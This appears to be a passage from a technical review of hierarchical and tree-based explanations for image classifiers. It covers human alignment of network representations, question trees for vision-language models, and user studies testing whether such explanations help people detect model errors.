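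How well the networks matched people also depended on the concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the choices by 45 properties that a statistical model had extracted from people's answers. Networks generally matched people well on food and animals, but did worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Networks trained only on ImageNet did clearly worse than the others on one animal property. Some ResNets did best on vehicles. A tree could therefore match people well in one branch and badly in another, and an average score for the whole tree would not show this.

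### Where the human levels go missing

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested the levels separately. They collected a new dataset, Levels, of choices made by 473 people on three types of question. Coarse questions show three images from different categories, fine questions show three images from one category, and boundary questions show two images from one category and one from another.

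| Question | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Boundary | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

Before retraining, some networks found category boundaries as reliably as people did. But a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet had the lowest coarse score, less than three points above guessing. Ordinary training teaches a network to separate each class from the others, which it can do without learning that a dog and a fish have more in common than a dog and a chair.

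*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because they rely more on background colour and texture.

The human agreement figures measure how often one person's answer matches the majority of the others who saw the same pictures. A model can exceed these figures without being better than people at the task, because its answers may be closer to the average opinion than a typical person's.

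### Teaching a network human similarities

THINGS has millions of human answers but only a few thousand images, and large networks trained directly on so few images quickly memorise them and lose other skills. In their retraining method, AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained one network to imitate people's answers and used it to train the others.

1. Take SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and freeze it. Learn a matrix and a constant vector that adjust its features to fit the human choices in THINGS. This raised its match with people from 44.24% to 61.7%.
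2. Use the adjusted features to sort ImageNet's images into 500 clusters. Draw ten million sets of three images, usually with two from one cluster and one from another, and record the adjusted network's answers.
3. Fine-tune other networks to reproduce those answers, with a penalty for moving their weights far from where they started.

The answers are probabilities, which preserve some of the overlap that a tree loses. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of images $a$ and $b$, the probability that they are the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

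$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose the similarities are 2.0 for bird and cat, 1.5 for bird and airplane, and 0.2 for cat and airplane. Airplane is then the odd one out with probability 56%, cat with 34%, and bird with 9%. A network trained on these numbers learns that a bird resembles both a cat and an airplane.

Coarse scores rose the most, by 19% to 94% of their original values. Before retraining, the ImageNet vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Retraining moved them towards other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse questions, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

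With only one labelled example per class, the networks' accuracy also improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

The changes also partly support WordNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues took basic and superordinate categories from it and measured how the distances between images changed. Images from the same basic category tended to move closer together, those sharing only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. This retraining did not use WordNet's tree, so the human choices evidently contain much of the same structure. But the teacher had already learned from captions, which may have supplied some of that structure.

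AligNet gives one answer for each set of pictures, while people's answers can change with context and differ between individuals and cultures. This limitation matters for any standard used to judge how well a model matches people.

### What this implies for a tree built from weights

A tree of classes does not use the boundaries between single classes, which networks learn well. The tree's upper nodes depend on relations between distant categories, where the networks matched people worst. If class weight vectors have the same weakness as image features, the top of an induced hierarchy, which readers see first, should be the part that least matches human categories.

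This is an inference, because neither study clustered class weight vectors or compared an induced hierarchy with human choices. The weakness could also be smaller in an NBDT, for two reasons. First, the lowest coarse score came from a vision transformer, and on THINGS the ResNets matched people more often than a transformer trained on the same images did. Second, a class weight vector belongs to a whole class, so it may be less sensitive to the background of any one picture.

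The WideResNet's CIFAR-10 tree is some evidence that the splits follow human categories, because its root separates the six animals from the four vehicles. Only one in every 2,431 possible binary trees has this split at its root, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this is an easy case, because the ten classes come from two very different groups. The coarse questions in Levels, by comparison, drew on 717 categories.

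One could test an induced hierarchy by asking people which of three classes is the odd one out. A binary tree also implies an odd one out for any three classes, namely the class that joins the other two last. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 form 120 such triples, and the test would count how many of the tree's answers match the choice of most people. A random tree would match about a third of them.

The test would reveal even one misplaced class. In a tree that splits animals from vehicles, placentals from birds and frogs, carnivores from ungulates, and motor vehicles from craft, moving bird next to airplane changes 29 of the 120 answers. The test would also replace the argument about birds with a measurement of what most people choose from a bird, a cat and an airplane.

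The tree supervision loss is unlikely to correct an unnatural grouping such as frog, cat and airplane, because it trains the network to follow whatever tree it is given. Human categories would have to shape the tree before this training. One way is to use WordNet's tree. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 reached 74.08% accuracy with that tree and 77.09% with the induced hierarchy. Another way would be to apply AligNet to the backbone, train a new last layer and build the tree by clustering that layer's rows. The resulting tree would probably match human categories better, but it would describe the altered network, not the original.

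### Trees made of parts and attributes

ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced in 2021, gives the nodes a human meaning from the start instead of naming them afterwards. It learns a small visual pattern, called a prototype, for each inner node. An image takes one branch if some part of it resembles the prototype and the other branch if none does. For a bird, successive nodes might check for a red throat and a striped wing.

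ProtoTree displays the prototype at each node as a patch from a training image. The patch has no name, so readers must guess whether the node responds to its colour, its shape or something else. Naming an NBDT's nodes requires a similar guess, but about a group of classes instead of one patch.

Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, start from words instead. They ask a language model for a tree of visual attributes for each class, such as a dog's wet nose or floppy ears. They find or generate 5 to 30 pictures of each attribute and run them through the vision network to get feature vectors. The method then assigns each training image to the attribute with the most similar vectors. It removes attributes that match few images, asks the language model for finer detail on those that match many, and repeats this five times.

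To explain a prediction, the method takes the class the network has already chosen and shows the attributes in that class's tree that lie nearest to the image. The attributes are easy to read, but the network doesn't use the tree to make its prediction. A dog picture can lie near pictures of wet noses because both show dogs' faces, even if noses don't affect the network's prediction. The explanation therefore needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other post-hoc tree.

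### Question trees for vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in words, so the nodes of a tree can hold ordinary questions. Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Visual Classification*, had a language model write such trees and a person correct them. Their tree for German traffic signs begins with "What's the sign's primary shape?" For each question, the vision-language model sees the whole picture and a list of allowed answers, and its choice determines the next question. As in hard inference, it can't go back and change an earlier choice.

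*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a larger benchmark, comparing the tree with a direct prompt to choose one class from the full list. The tests covered traffic signs, handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of everyday objects (MSCOCO), with 850 to 1,000 images in each set. Each table cell gives accuracy with the direct prompt, then with the tree.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.2 11B | Qwen-VL Max |
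|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.14% → 57.71% | 37.07% → 33.19% | 47.06% → 24.64% |
| Digits | 91.50% → 34.60% | 59.30% → 7.70% | 94.40% → 29.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.90% → 76.00% | 36.70% → 16.40% | 77.60% → 56.60% |
| Everyday objects | 72.82% → 46.71% | 23.76% → 3.65% | 74.82% → 39.65% |

The tree did worse in all 12 comparisons, by 4 to 65 points. It also needed 2.5 to 6.3 times as many calls to the model.

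The result is less uniform than it looks in the table. Mesabah and colleagues tried up to ten wordings of the direct prompt on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and the table uses the best wording for traffic signs. Averaged over the wordings, LLaMA's direct accuracy on traffic signs was only 16.57%, half its accuracy with the tree, and direct prompting's lead with GPT-4o shrank to two points. On CIFAR-10, direct prompting stayed ahead for every model.

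Adding written descriptions of the classes and the image to both methods put the tree ahead on traffic signs for GPT-4o (65.04% against 63.60%) and Qwen-VL (52.28% against 48.95%). The tree still lost the other ten comparisons. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

### Why following the questions lowered accuracy

Mesabah and colleagues trace the losses to several causes. One is that a model may correctly identify the visual features of a class from its name but fail to find them in an image. The researchers asked the tree's questions once with only the class name and once with only the image. On average, the models did 9.5 to 13.8 points worse with the image. For CIFAR-10, LLaMA answered every question correctly from the name but only 57.71% from the image.

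Some of this gap may come from the questions rather than from the models' ability to recognize what is in the images. The CIFAR-10 tree that Elmansoury and colleagues describe separates deer from horses with a question about whether the picture shows antlers. The expected answer for the word "deer" is "yes", but a female deer usually has no antlers, so an accurate answer about her picture leads to "horse". In their traffic-sign tree, the question about a pedestrian came before the question about a pedestrian with a child, so every sign showing both was classified as an ordinary pedestrian sign.

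Errors also accumulate along a path. In a small sample of everyday objects, GPT-4o answered 88.2% of the questions correctly. The average path in that tree had just over six questions. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4o would get six in a row right 47% of the time, which is close to its accuracy of 46.71% with the full set. With direct prompting, there is no early answer that can rule out the correct class.

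Part of the loss came from how the program read the models' replies. It looked for one of the allowed answers in the text and counted the path as wrong if it found none, which happened in 10.8% to 22.0% of cases. LLaMA caused most of these failures. More forgiving matching rules raised the tree's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Showing GPT-4o the full list of classes at every node didn't close it either.

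The shape of the tree may matter too. Standard methods for growing decision trees favour questions that divide the remaining classes evenly, because each answer then rules out more of them. In these trees, the models answered 81.6% of the evenly dividing questions correctly, compared with 88.2% of the lopsided ones. The relation was weak and covers only four trees, but it suggests that a question can narrow down the classes efficiently and still be hard to answer from an image. Mesabah and colleagues recommend testing trees that prioritise questions that are easy to answer visually.

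The digits provide the clearest evidence that a readable tree need not describe how a model recognises things. Qwen-VL identified 94.40% of the digits when asked directly but correctly answered only 24.00% of the tree's questions about their shapes, so it can hardly have relied on those answers to recognise the digits.

An NBDT avoids some of these losses because retraining fits the network to the tree's branches, every decision uses the same set of logits, and soft inference weighs every path instead of committing to one. But the computation doesn't use the node names, so replacing "animal" with another word wouldn't change the prediction. In a question tree, the wording helps determine the answer, and a person can correct a bad question by rewriting it.

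## Does the tree help people to catch the model's errors?

A tree that groups classes as people do should be easier to check, but people won't necessarily catch more mistakes with it. Wan and colleagues adopted the ability to notice sizable mistakes as their test of interpretability, but the earlier work they credit for it doesn't quite define interpretability that way. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as something that can't be measured directly. They measure three abilities it is supposed to improve: predicting the model's output, knowing when to follow the model, and noticing its mistakes.

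### What happened when people could see a model's workings

In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some could see the formula. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow them any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula.

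To test whether people noticed mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad price than people who couldn't. The third experiment found no difference. In the fourth, the harmful effect returned, but it disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms. According to the paper, the details of the formula probably distracted people from the apartment.

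Wan and colleagues took their standard from experiments in which a transparent model never helped people correct its mistakes and usually made them worse at it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that decision trees might give different results, which is a good reason to test an NBDT on people directly.

### Finding the one wrong prediction

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys, using ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, each person saw three pictures and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified, without seeing the model's final answers. One group saw the tree's path up to the last decision, with its probabilities, while the other saw saliency maps and class probabilities. Each group gave 600 responses.

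With the tree, 237 responses were right (39.5%), compared with 87 (14.5%) with the saliency maps. Random guessing would give about 200, so the tree group did only slightly better than guessing, though Wan and colleagues describe its result as nearly three times better than that of the saliency group. If the responses were independent, guessing would produce 237 or more right answers about once in a thousand tries, so the small improvement over guessing is probably real.

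The saliency result is much stranger. A score of 87 is almost ten standard deviations below guessing, so people weren't just choosing at random. Something led them to the correctly classified pictures. They may have misread the question, or a few odd-looking pictures may have drawn most of the answers. Whatever the reason, a reader who discarded the picture each person chose and guessed between the other two would be right about 256 times, more often than the tree group. The gap between 237 and 87 therefore can't measure how much the tree helps.

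The two groups also had different information. With the model's prediction hidden, a saliency map doesn't show the predicted class, but the tree's path reveals much about it. Anyone who sees "vehicle" beside a picture of a bird can spot the mistake, but they would spot it just as easily if an ordinary network had printed "truck". The study didn't compare the tree with a network's predicted class and confidence, which people would normally see without a tree.

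The probabilities may have helped too, since a person could ignore the node names and pick the picture with the least certain path. A recent test without human participants suggests that a model's confidence is a better guide to its errors than a saliency map. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked which signals separated two networks' correct findings on chest X-rays from their false alarms. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, a measure of the networks' confidence ranked a correct finding above a false one about 65% of the time. A measure of how much the saliency map concentrated on the chest did so 48% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. Showing people the tree's probabilities without its node names would separate the two possible sources of help in the survey.

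Wan and colleagues offer a reason why the tree group missed 363 of the errors. The survey hid the last split, between two single classes, where about 37% of the tree's mistakes happen. This lowers the best possible score, but not by enough to explain the result. People who found every error on the visible part of the path and guessed at the rest would have got about 452 right. The group's score of 237 is what we would expect if they recognised about 15% of the visible errors and guessed otherwise.

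The node names may have made some of those errors hard to see. If the tree mistook a deer for a frog, for example, the path could include "animal" and "chordate", which are both true of a deer.

### Following the tree on blurred pictures

The second survey tested whether people follow the model when they should. Wan and colleagues blurred pictures so heavily that people without help classified only 163 of 600 correctly. They then showed people similarly blurred pictures along with the ordinary network's answer and its confidence, and the tree's answer and its path. The two answers always differed. The tree was right on 30% of the pictures, the network on another 30%, and neither on the remaining 40%.

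People now got 255 of 600 responses right. Overall, 312 responses agreed with the tree, 167 with the network and 119 with neither. Wan and colleagues take the 52% agreement with the tree as a sign of improved trust, even though the tree was right only 30% of the time.

The tree and the network were equally accurate, so people had no reason to follow the tree nearly twice as often as the network. If each picture received about the same number of responses, the tree was right for 180 responses, so at least 132 of the 312 people who agreed with it accepted a wrong answer.

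People used some judgement. If they had followed each model at these rates regardless of whether it was right, at most about 191 responses would have been correct, even counting every correct answer that people who rejected both could have given. The correct answers beyond that number could have come from the path or from the picture, since even a blurred outline can rule out one of two suggestions. Everyone who got help saw both models' answers, so the survey doesn't show what the path added. Measuring that would require a third group that saw the same two answers without the path.

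### Trusted, or trusted when right?

Wan and colleagues don't report separately how often people followed the tree when it was right and when it was wrong, so the 52% figure doesn't show whether the path helped people to catch errors. People might have followed the tree every time it was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong, which would make the path a useful guide. Or they might have followed it 52% of the time in both cases, which would mean the path made the tree persuasive without helping anyone judge its answers.

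Their third survey has the same problem. It asked people which of two "experts" they trusted more. Both gave the same answer, but one explained it with a saliency map and the other with the tree. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree, and when the answer was wrong, 73.5% did.

Wan and colleagues regard this as further support for the tree, but a preference that grows when the answer is wrong is at least as worrying as it is encouraging. When both experts are wrong, the best response is to trust neither, and the percentages leave out everyone who chose that option. They therefore show which explanation people preferred, but not whether people noticed the mistake.

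*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured both rates for four kinds of explanation. Participants saw a bird photograph and a model's explanation of its prediction, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Grad-CAM and BagNet explain predictions with heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both match parts of the image to patches from training pictures, but only ProtoTree uses a tree.

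| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Only the last column matters for catching errors. People believed ProtoTree's predictions nearly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Each study had 50 people, so a difference of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance.

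In a second task, people made the last two decisions of a ProtoTree themselves, which led them to one of four species. They chose the right one 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Kim and colleagues asked people to point out the first step they disagreed with, people judged the prediction correctly 52.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They scored 86.5% on a simple practice tree, so a failure to understand trees doesn't explain these results.

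An NBDT might do better than ProtoTree. Its nodes have names, while ProtoTree's have image patches, and people's ratings of how well a patch matched the picture had almost no correlation with the model's own (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for hiding the numbers that show how strongly each patch matched, whereas Wan and colleagues showed people the branch probabilities. Even so, the ProtoTree results make it unsafe to assume that people can check a model just because it presents its decisions one at a time.

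Liking explanations can also lead people to accept a model that makes more errors. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Yet the explanations didn't reliably help them find the model's errors.

### Hierarchical explanations in newer studies

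Studies from 2025 and 2026 more often measure people's opinions of an explanation than their ability to use it. Of these, *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests the model most like an NBDT. This image classifier predicts a broad class, such as dog, and a narrow one, such as Tibetan mastiff, and gives visual features as reasons for each. Fifty people rated explanations for 35 ImageNet pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. For helping them understand the classification, they gave the two-level explanations 3.39 and those from an earlier one-level model 2.85.

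The question asked why the model had chosen the correct class, so nobody had to spot a mistake. But the design suggests a way to improve an NBDT's path, which for a cat consists largely of very broad categories and intermediate biological groups. Xie and colleagues left out categories as broad as "animal" because they are hard to tie to visible features, and avoided intermediate biological groups partly because people may not know their names.

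*HiBRIDGE* (2026) shows that people can prefer an explanation that is no more useful to them. It tested explanations of how a robot manages a group conversation. Participants who saw hierarchical and flat explanations side by side chose the hierarchical ones significantly more often, but neither kind made them better at predicting what the robot would do next. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to visual ones raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust, but those ratings don't show whether the model deserved that trust.

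*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a model that answers questions about document images and highlights its evidence in steps. Participants reliably told correct predictions from incorrect ones, and could often find the right answer from the explanation alone. That may be because the highlighted text can contain the answer itself, which a person can read and check, whereas a tree node called "carnivore" offers no such evidence.

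People can also take displayed uncertainty into account when deciding how much to trust a model. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw visual explanations put more trust in the model that was objectively more certain. This would help users of an NBDT to the extent that its probabilities are low when it is wrong, but the CIFAR-10 tree confidently called a bear a dog.

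### Using uneven certainty to find ambiguous labels

Wan and colleagues also used the probabilities along the path to look for pictures with more than one reasonable label. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, the tree may give high probabilities to "animal" and "carnivore" but similar probabilities to "dog" and "cat" at the end. For an unclear picture, the probabilities would more likely be close to even at every step.

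Entropy puts a number on this uncertainty. For a node that gives one branch probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when the branches are equally likely and 0 when the node is certain. If the dog-and-cat picture gets 99%, 98% and 52% along its path, the entropies are 0.08, 0.14 and nearly 1.00. An unclear picture with 60% at every node has an entropy of 0.97 each time. Its decisions are all uncertain, but they don't differ from one another. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for pictures whose entropies differed most along the path, a property they call "path entropy".

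The pictures that Wan and colleagues show from the top of this ranking often contain several objects, any of which could have supplied the label. For comparison, they show pictures that made an ordinary network uncertain, and most of these don't look ambiguous. The idea is plausible, but they support it only with selected examples and don't report how many of the highest-ranked pictures in a large sample had ambiguous labels.

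Path entropy can also be high because the model can't distinguish two similar classes, even when the picture's label is good. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for Norfolk and Norwich terriers, which look very similar. Given a clear photograph of one, a tree might assign almost all the probability to terriers but split it evenly between the two breeds. To see how often this happens, annotators could judge a few hundred of the pictures with the highest path entropy, mixed with pictures for which an ordinary network's two highest probabilities were nearly equal. The annotators wouldn't be told how the pictures were chosen.

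If the ranking proved reliable, it might help people more than the path does. In the apartment experiments, a warning about unusual cases improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the formula. A high path entropy could trigger a similar warning for images, but Wan and colleagues did not test such a warning on people.
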